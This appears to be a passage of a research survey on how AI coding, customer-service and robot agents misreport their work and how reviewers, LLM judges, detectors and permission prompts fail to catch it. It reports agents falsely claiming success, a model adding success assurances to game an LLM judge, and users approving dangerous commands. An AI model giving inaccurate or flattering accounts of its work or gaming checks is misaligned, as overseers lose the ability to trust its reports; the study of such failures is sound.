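Tang, Chen and colleagues (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026) combined an earlier version of this dataset with a second one and searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A language model found 16,118, and two experts judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Problems became less frequent over time, but the share involving inaccurate self-reports grew.

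Complaints about false reports can become a larger share of all complaints while falling in number. Suppose developers once raised 100 problems per 100 sessions, 20 of them about false reports, and later raised 60 per 100 sessions, 15 of them about false reports. The share rises from 20% to 25%, but the number falls by a quarter. Developers can also object only to errors they notice, so these figures don't measure how many false reports they believed.

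### A database repair that created no tables

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* starts from 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labeled as inaccurate self-reports. It keeps the cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported.

In one case, a developer's server was producing errors because its database lacked some tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors.

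When the developer objected, the agent reread the routine. The routine processed a list of database commands in chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment, presumably to skip text that was not a command. Every chunk began with a comment, so the routine discarded them all and created no tables.

The agent had added the calls, and a reviewer who read the change would have seen them. But it mistakenly treated a call to the routine as proof that the tables existed. Restarting the server or listing the database's tables would have tested the claim directly, but the agent left that to the developer.

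### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

The researchers classified 339 admitted claims from 258 cases. They could not classify another 56 because the records did not show what state the work had been in. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes for a project.

| Category | Claims | Example |
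|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69%) | An agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, but had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13%) | An agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12%) | An agent blamed silent audio on one browser function without ruling out other causes |
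| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | An agent said a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had closed more than an hour before the fix existed |

Overstated claims of success took three slightly overlapping forms. The most common, with 110 claims, was calling work complete when a required part was missing. In 71 claims, the work failed under a condition the agent had promised to handle. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect.

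In 56 claims, including the one about the database repair, an agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. Another agent tested a plugin in a stand-in for the program that would normally run it. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds there, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

Some of these claims are false, while others are only unsupported. The to-do list had ten items, so "14" was wrong. The browser function may have caused the silence, but the agent had not run the tests that would show this. Unsupported claims need more evidence or more modest wording. For the plugin, the researchers suggest reporting the result of the limited test and adding that startup in the real program still needs to be checked. The user would then have had the useful result and known what to do next.

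The 69% figure covers only errors that developers noticed and agents admitted. Developers are more likely to notice a server that keeps crashing than a wrong explanation of a bug, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims.

### How common the errors are and what they cost

To estimate how often reports go wrong, the researchers randomly sampled 500 other sessions and took one report from each where they could. This left 435 reports about work the agent had done. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another checked the result. They called a claim faithful if the records fully supported it, including the conditions and software version it referred to, and unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it clearly went beyond them. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

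The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37%. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The 37% has a sampling margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points in either direction. The true share could also be higher, because they could not settle every claim and may have missed some.

The 37% figure is not the share of tasks that failed. The agent that miscounted the to-do list had created the four new items correctly, and an agent that openly reports an unfinished task has written a faithful report.

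In the admitted cases, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. Half the cases took less than 5.6 minutes, but one in ten took more than 32. These times exclude the developer's reading and thinking, but they include finishing the work as well as correcting the report. For example, when the agent had sent its changes to the wrong place, it had to find the contributor's copy of the project, send the changes there and check that they had arrived.

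Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. After the first complaint in each case, the figure was still 31%. The false report may not be the only reason, since the software was often still broken.

### Checking each claim against the records

The researchers then built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to list the claims in a report and look for evidence about each one in the agent's records. Its instructions draw on the four categories. For comparison, they gave the same model the same report and records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

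They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates. Any claim a method didn't flag counts as approved.

| Measure | Simple question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims approved (false approval rate) | 195 of 484 (40%) | 63 of 484 (13%) |
| Faithful claims flagged (false rejection rate) | 78 of 1,872 (4%) | 42 of 1,872 (2%) |
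| Approved claims that were faithful (precision) | 90% | 97% |
| Macro-F1 | 80.4% | 93.1% |

The study's main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. For unfaithful claims, F1 combines the share of the method's flags that are correct with the share of unfaithful claims it flags, and is high only if both shares are high.

FaithDetector made fewer errors of both kinds, so its advantage did not come just from flagging problems more often. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector detected the difference, while the model given the simple question missed it. Much of the improvement may come from checking every claim in turn. The test compared two complete procedures, so it cannot show how much the four categories contributed.

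The researchers also judged which claims were unfaithful, and they acknowledge that their labels may share errors with FaithDetector's. Sometimes their standards differed from FaithDetector's. One agent reported that a standard installation command had created a file, as that command normally does. The researchers accepted this claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

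Developers could use such a detector to train agents to write better reports, but an agent might learn to satisfy the detector instead. The researchers point to Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an LLM judge without making the predictions more accurate. An agent could also avoid false claims by saying very little. The researchers therefore suggest testing whether a scoring system gives accurate reports higher scores than exaggerated or needlessly cautious ones.

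### False success in customer service

A customer usually has no record of what the agent did. Advani studied 9,876 runs by customer service agents on the tau2-bench benchmark. A program played the customer, and the benchmark scored each run by whether the data was correct at the end. Advani sorted the failed runs by how the agent had described them. A false success is a failed run that the agent described as done.

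| Type of service | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs. Across all runs, about one in ten airline and retail conversations ended in false success, compared with fewer than one in 200 telecom conversations.

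In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the service independently, so it could object immediately if an agent wrongly announced a repair, as the developer did after restarting the server. Advani suggests that such checks may discourage false success. However, the 3% represents only 15 runs, and telecom was the only type of service in which the customer could check. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that checking caused the low rate.

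Advani assigned the labels by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as admitted failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were labeled unclear. This method is crude, since an agent that gave a refund against the airline's policy and accurately reported it would fail the task and might be labeled a false success. But a person who read 100 of the runs labeled as false successes in full agreed with 92 of the labels.

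The rate of false success ranged from 13% of failed runs for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it replies, but Advani found that it tended to give reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The eight models tested date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

A second set of tasks, AppWorld, avoided the problem of interpreting phrases because its agents, which operated simulated apps, recorded "success" or "fail" in a database. In 76% of 1,879 failed runs, the agent had recorded success. These models are much older, from 2024 or earlier. The 76% excludes runs that ended without a recorded status and two agent designs that never recorded "fail", so it isn't a general rate of false success.

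### Why a word counter beat the judges

Companies often use LLM judges to monitor their agents, but the judges in this study could hardly tell a false success from a real one. Advani tested five models with several sets of instructions, and the highest AUROC was 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Giving the judges the full task description, including the actions the agent should have taken, did not raise the highest score.

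The agents' confident language seems to have misled the judges. When three of them rated how likely a run was to have failed, on a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with wording such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Advani found this gap even when every run in the comparison had failed, so differences in success can't explain it. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.58 when it read the whole conversation and 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's last message, which suggests that the message contributed to its errors.

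A much simpler program did better. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a run, giving less weight to those that appear in many runs, and learns from labeled examples which ones are associated with false success. It scored 0.85 on tasks outside its examples, and a variant that combined word counts using decision trees scored 0.83.

The program never checks whether a refund exists. It learned to recognize failure from examples of these particular tasks, whereas the judges received no examples. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.70. Adding 100 examples of each outcome from the new type of service raised it to 0.83. A company using this method would first need to reliably check the outcomes of some of its own runs to label the examples.

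Another difficulty is that Advani selected the false successes, but not the real ones, by their wording, so a program that counts words might have learned only the selection rule. Two tests suggest that it learned more than that. Ignoring the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered the AUROC of the decision-tree version by only 0.001, and leaving out the agent's last message still gave an AUROC of 0.92. Both tests used a random split of the runs, which produced higher scores than testing on new tasks.

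Advani also reports that when each method could flag 10% of runs for a person to review, the decision-tree version caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the program's test but about 45% in the judge's. At that rate, even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of runs. The AUROC comparison is fairer because AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are.

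The judges' AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld is even weaker evidence. Every run had failed, and the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would answer no every time, so its AUROC would depend only on meaningless differences in confidence. The judges could not tell which agents had admitted failure, but they may still have recognized that the runs had failed.

All five judges date from 2024 or 2025. The newer judges of web and phone agents described earlier made far fewer false approvals, and FaithDetector caught most unfaithful claims. Those tests used different tasks, so they do not show exactly how much newer models would improve on 0.64. But they suggest that a judge should compare each claim with the records instead of judging the conversation as a whole.

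### Robots that had already seen the failure

Robot agents also announce success when they have failed, even when their cameras show the failure. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave two coding agents control of simulated robot arms for 30 tasks, such as setting a table or inserting a graphics card. The agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, both much newer models than Advani's judges. Each agent had to decide when it had finished, because reaching the goal did not end a run. A separate program scored the result.

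| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent declared complete | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed runs the agent declared complete | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims a fresh judge recognized from the final images | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| False claims made without another look | 69.7% | 92.1% |

A user who believed every claim would have had a false approval rate of 82% with Claude Code and 71% with Codex, even though about three in four claims were true.

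The last two rows cover 23 of the tasks. The fresh judge saw only images that the agent had already received. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model without the history of the run. It recognized four in five of the failures that Codex had called successes, so the model could interpret the images in these cases. But a judge that called every run a failure would recognize all of them, so the judge's error rate on successful runs matters too.

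Some failures were hard to see, such as a T-shirt folded two centimeters out of line, which was off by only about eight pixels in the main camera's image. The agent could have caught others just by looking again. In a separate test on a real robot, a Claude Code program placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, then declared the task complete.

Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object correctly, but the agent still declared most failed runs complete. Reporting failed movements to the agent reduced that share from 87.5% to 81.2%. Making the robot retry them reduced it to 75.0% but did not improve the success rate. A robot can place every domino in its planned position and still leave them too far apart to knock each other over.

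The share of failures that an agent calls successes can also rise while the agent improves. Across three ways of controlling the robot, Claude Code's success rate rose from 57.8% to 75.6% when it could write short programs instead of choosing one movement at a time, but the share of failed runs it declared complete also rose, from 71.1% to 86.4%. Because fewer runs failed, false claims still fell from about 30% of all runs to 21%, calculated by multiplying each failure rate by the share of failures declared complete.

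### A repair that worked for less than a second

An agent can check its work properly and still be wrong if it checks too soon. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing faults in running business software. One experiment changed a task so that a hidden process, which the agent could not reach, restored a database fault about once a second. No repair would last, and the agent then had to report whether it had resolved the fault.

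In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had repaired the fault. Before each of these reports, it tested the database with a write, which succeeded in the moment before the fault returned. In the other six runs, the agent correctly reported that the fault remained. On the unmodified task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly all 17 times.

Fu and colleagues designed this experiment to test their scoring system, which rejected all 11 false reports because it monitored the software after the agent had finished. They present the result as evidence about the scoring system, not the agents. But the experiment also shows a third kind of error, distinct from false and unsupported claims about finished work. The agent had relevant evidence, because the database worked when the agent checked it. However, its claim that the fault was resolved also covered the time after the check,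 when the database stopped working again.

None of these studies shows that an agent intended to deceive anyone. The 11 false reports followed tests that had passed, so overconfidence explains them better than lying does. The robot agents had images of their failures but usually did not look again before claiming success. The FaithDetector study compared reports with work records, which shows whether a claim had support but not why the agent made it. To show intent, a study would need evidence that an agent recognized a failure and reported success anyway. Training could also favor confident reports without any such intent, as with the reward for hiding error messages described earlier.

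Agents also stopped too early on the ordinary Incident-Arena tasks. In 595 runs, the agent made only part of the necessary repair. It declared the repair complete in 549 of them, but only 15 of the 595 passed. In 782 failed runs, the repair was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next event that triggered the fault.

On 11 of 12 tasks with enough data, agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action succeeded more often than those that took at least five minutes. The average difference across the 12 tasks was 20 percentage points. Many of the slower agents kept making changes and undid their own repairs. One common mistake was to move scheduled maintenance from one unsafe time to another. Fu and colleagues recommend testing a repair under normal traffic and otherwise leaving it alone. Their scoring system monitors the software for three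 minutes after the agent stops, then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again.

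## Code accepted because the visible checks pass

Instead of relying on an agent's report, developers can run tests, which execute the code and compare its results with the right answers. But when Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers code that passed its checks despite a silent defect, the programmers submitted it unfixed 61% of the time. Experienced maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, rejected much of the AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's tests.

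### A refund the code ignored

All 36 participants knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed. The researchers planted the defects and varied the order between participants.

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand in a program only after they ran a set of checks and it passed. They saw the result but not the tests, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. A visibly failing program failed these checks, and a comment explained the problem.

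In the billing task, the program had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The defective version treated a refund like a cancellation and left it out too. The amounts below are invented to show which tests would reveal this:

| Test | Correct total | Defective program's total |
|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $25 cancelled | $40 | $40 |
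| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 |

A programmer would learn nothing about refunds from running the first two tests. The second looks thorough, though, because it tries one of the special cases in the instructions.

The billing defect was the easiest of the six to catch. In the next table, "caught" means the participant handed in a program without the defect.

| Task | Silent defect | Caught | Average confidence (1–5) |
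|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Left members out of their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Used the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Used a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
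| Combine duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The hardest defect to catch was a "less than or equal to" that should have been "less than", which mattered only when one class started at the exact minute another ended. Catch rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the defects, so the overall false approval rate of 61% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

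### Where the checking stopped

In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome, participants went beyond the required checks, such as by running an example or asking the agent to look for mistakes. But many of these extra checks could not have revealed the defect.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required checks | 33 | 32 |
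| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Handed in a program without the defect | 10 | 18 |

The last row includes two programs that participants fixed without a targeted test. In 23 tasks, participants did only general extra checking, such as rerunning the example they already had or telling the agent to "check" the code without saying what to check. In five others, they produced evidence of the defect but did not realize what it meant. Four times, they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

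One participant who did better noticed that "the supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior", tried it and saw the program fail. This requires working out what the existing checks leave untested, which is a different skill from running more checks.

Participants caught 28% of the silent defects in the first round. The researchers then showed them how their first three programs had done, and in the second round they caught 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checking than before, but their checks were better aimed and they more often understood the results. After seeing the feedback, one participant suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully. Developers at work don't usually get such prompt feedback on what they missed, so the first round may be closer to ordinary conditions.

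### Confidence, time and thoroughness

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that the program met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. A team that rechecked only the programs rated 3 or lower would have rechecked nine of those 43. In round one, confidence averaged 4.30 when the defect was caught and 4.12 when it was missed. In round two, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. One rater in the APPS experiment was similarly sure of a wrong program.

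Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so the difference does not show how much a slower review would help. Time also does not explain why some tasks were harder than others. Participants spent 6.1 minutes on billing and 8.7 on merging class times, but caught nine times as many defects in billing.

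They also spent more of the task not typing when they caught a defect, an average of 62% compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time, but a manager who measured activity would count it as idleness.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

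Python skill seemed to help. The six beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents, heart rate and breathing did not predict success, and eye movements did not predict it reliably.

### After a visible failure

A visible failure might make people more careful with the next program. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after the round's visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when the agent had written a correct program in between. Overall, they caught roughly 40% of silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure.

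Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly restores people's attention and that one success undoes this. The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty. However, the 11 tasks came from just six people. If the extra attention had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 40%, its level before the failure. Instead, it fell to 9%, which would mean that the correct program left people less careful than they had been at the start. That is possible, but a few participants who rarely caught anything could also have produced the drop.

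Two of every three programs the agent wrote in the experiment were faulty, far more than participants might expect from a good agent. If a long run of correct work makes people less careful, they might catch fewer defects in everyday use. But developers who know their own software and will have to deal with its bugs have more reason to check it closely than someone writing a small program for a study.

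### When the check itself is wrong

A developer could review a short statement of what an agent's code should do, instead of reading all of the code, and let the computer enforce it. Such a statement, called an assertion, raises an error if a condition is false. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. Their 86 participants each judged ten assertions written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, balanced between correct and incorrect ones.

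Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions, but also 51% of the incorrect ones. Treated as a binary score, their verdicts have an AUROC of about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

One function in the study returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. An incorrect assertion for it kept duplicates from the first list. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of the participants who judged this assertion rejected it, while 92% accepted the correct one for the same function.

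Participants' average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether or not they judged it correctly. As in the study of silent defects, they were quicker when they made mistakes, taking an average of 97 seconds to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to reject one. Here they did not have to repair anything, so the extra time went only into judging the assertion.

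Explanations in plain English didn't improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with no explanation. Kaufman and Murali also found no evidence that experienced programmers did better. This conflicts with the other study's results by skill level, but that study had only 13 beginners and advanced programmers combined, so the difference may not mean much.

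In a follow-up with ten other programmers, participants who thought an assertion was wrong usually worked through an example that would break it. They mostly did this to confirm an existing suspicion, so someone who never becomes suspicious may not look for such an example.

### Maintainers and the benchmark's tests

The programmers in both studies were working with unfamiliar code. METR instead recruited four maintainers who knew the code well. They came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, and reviewed AI-written patches (code changes) for 95 real problems from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

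The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work. METR then compared the share of problems each model solved according to the tests with the share for which the maintainers accepted its patch. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate.

The adjustment uses the 47 human-written patches mentioned earlier, which the projects had already merged, or added to their official code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

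adjusted rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives 33%, which is 24 points below 58% after rounding.

By the same figures, maintainers accepted about 39% of passing patches, or 58% after the adjustment, so about 42% would not have been good enough to merge. This is the "roughly half" reported earlier.

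Not all of these patches were broken. The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting them ranged from failing to solve the problem or breaking other code to poor style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Someone who only needs the program to run might be happy with a patch that a maintainer would reject for being too long. Software that others must maintain for years has to meet a higher standard, which the tests don't measure.

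The gap also differed between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether pytest has stricter standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

### What the 68% says about hypothetical reviews

If the projects' earlier decisions to merge the human-written patches are treated as the real outcome, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32% of those patches in their hypothetical reviews. Without the human patches for comparison, the AI-written code would have looked much worse than it was.

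Several differences from real review could explain why the maintainers were stricter. They couldn't use the projects' automated checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. Standards may also have changed since the original decisions. Asking for changes creates less work in an experiment, because nobody has to write or review a second version. In a real project, a maintainer might merge a nearly finished patch and tidy it up later. The maintainers did think most of the human patches were nearly finished, rating about 85% of them at least 80% of the way to being ready.

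Dividing by 0.68 is a reasonable but rough correction, because that figure comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Over that range, the share of passing AI patches that fell short would run from 27% to 50%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its error margins.

The correction also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Suppose that a share g of the passing AI patches are good, that maintainers accept 68% of good patches, and that they accept a share e of bad ones. The share they accept is then

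0.68g + e(1 − g)

With an acceptance rate of 39%, g is 58% if e is zero and about 51% if maintainers accept one bad patch in ten. The human patches can't be used to measure e because they were all good enough to merge. To measure it, METR would have had to include patches known to be bad, much as Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects.

Maintainers might also have recognized some human patches from their projects' history and judged them more leniently, which would make the adjustment too small. METR found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they reviewed more attempts at the same problem.

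### One attempt, without feedback

METR does not present its result as a limit on what AI agents can do. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. A fair comparison would let both people and agents revise, and would measure how long each took to produce an acceptable patch.

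Some conditions favored the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and told maintainers to ignore missing tests, though maintainers would normally expect a developer to supply them. The problems were also small: human solutions averaged about 17 lines.

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found one problem where a valid patch had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit, described earlier, found overly strict tests much more often, but its sample of tasks was not typical.

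The choice of check also changes how capable a model appears. METR estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are imprecise because the benchmark has few long tasks.

Test scores may also have risen faster than acceptance rates. The difference was 9.6 points a year after acceptance rates were adjusted, but it was only weakly significant and shrank when METR included only models that were the best available at release. The gap might differ for newer models.

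### Less human review at one company

Real reviews are sometimes much lighter than METR's. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, it labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

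The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Another study, *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026), found that reviews became faster and more permissive after projects adopted agents, but the same happened in projects without them, which suggests that agents may not be the only reason for lighter reviews.

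Lighter review did not cause an obvious drop in quality at the company. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. But the total number of pull requests was growing, so a smaller share could still mean more reverts. He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8 and reverts by 1.4.

The study period included the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so these results cover newer models than METR's, though the company's records don't show which model wrote which code. The researchers also found no rise in follow-up bug fixes, but they could not link fixes to particular files. Their measures don't capture outages and other incidents, or defects that nobody corrected.

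### Fixes and reverts after merging

Other researchers have followed individual changes after they were merged, mostly using AIDev, a large collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that fixed a problem in an earlier one within 30 days. People and an LLM judge then confirmed the connections.

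Of the agents' merged pull requests, 3.68% were followed by at least one confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of those written by people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. About 70% of the fixes to agents' work came from the same agent.

These low percentages measure how often code was fixed, not how often it was defective. A silent defect gets fixed only if somebody notices it, and the programmers in the experiment missed most of theirs even though they had the requirements in front of them. A higher fix rate could also mean that people check agents' code more closely.

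*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that developers reverted 6.1% of merged pull requests by OpenAI's Codex within 90 days, compared with 14.5% of those by the agent Devin and 11.5% of those by people. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate.

The method searched later changes to each pull request's most-changed file for commit messages that mentioned a revert, so it could count the reversal of some other change to that file. It also missed bad code that somebody rewrote without mentioning a revert. Many of the agents' pull requests came from projects outside the human comparison group, and people may have given each agent different kinds of work.

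Researchers have also tried measuring how long code lasts before someone changes it. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show how much the answer depends on the method. They made 22 comparisons between Devin's code and human code across projects. Devin's code appeared to need changing sooner in 15 of them when they treated every line as independent, but in only three when they accounted for how one edit often changes many lines in the same project. Code from agents that people supervised more closely, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. But code can also last because nobody uses it or has noticed its faults.

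The AIDev pull requests in these three studies are mostly from 2025, so the agents are old by now. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a Harvard paper, covers a newer model, Claude Fable 5, which developers temporarily lost access to in June 2026. Most went back to the older Opus 4.8, and the rate at which they merged work barely changed. The two models' code may still have differed in quality, since a merge means only that somebody accepted the code.

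### Running the merged code again

The most direct check is to run the merged code to test whether it does what its author claimed. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 merged changes that agents had said would make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. The precision of these approvals was therefore 60%, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

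Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that the projects' tests did not cover, so the maintainers could not have learned of this from the tests. Different behavior isn't always a bug, but a change meant only to improve speed should normally not alter the results.

Reviewers may approve a code change on little evidence, as happened with one that Devin made to the scheduling software Cal.com. Devin said it had cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and it added a test requiring the calculation to finish within two seconds. A maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second, but code 14 times slower than Devin claimed would still have passed. The change was merged about an hour after Devin proposed it, and nobody reported measuring the speed again.

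Qi and colleagues also reran 23 speed improvements that maintainers had rejected and confirmed only six. The researchers selected and tested the accepted and rejected changes differently, so this is weak evidence that maintainers can tell good changes from bad ones. Across the larger set of 1,262 changes, acceptance was no higher when an agent included tests of any kind. Acceptance depended much more on the agent's record in the project, rising from about a third for agents with little or no record to 70% for those with a good one.

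## Commands approved before they run

A command that deletes files or sends data can do damage as soon as it runs, so coding agents often ask for permission first. When Anthropic tested this safeguard in 2026, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

### What a permission prompt shows

In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user sees the proposed command and decides whether to allow it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a "don't ask again" option for people who want fewer interruptions.

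An approval prompt shows the command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent building a program that relies on a component an attacker has altered. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, so even a user who reads it carefully has no reason to refuse. When the command runs, a script inside the component reads the user's private login key and changes the user's settings.

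According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), products tend to show the exact changes when an agent wants to edit a file, but most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line.

People may approve a harmful command because they didn't read it, or because they read it but couldn't tell from the text what it would do. Asking for approval less often might make people more attentive, but it would not help them see what a build command does.

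### Approval rates of 93% and 97%

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It described "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% mentioned earlier is the rate Anthropic gave in August.

Neither figure measures error, because nobody checked which commands were harmful. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users had become less careful or that the agent was proposing fewer bad commands.

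The rates also leave out every action that ran without a permission prompt. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

### One dangerous command per session

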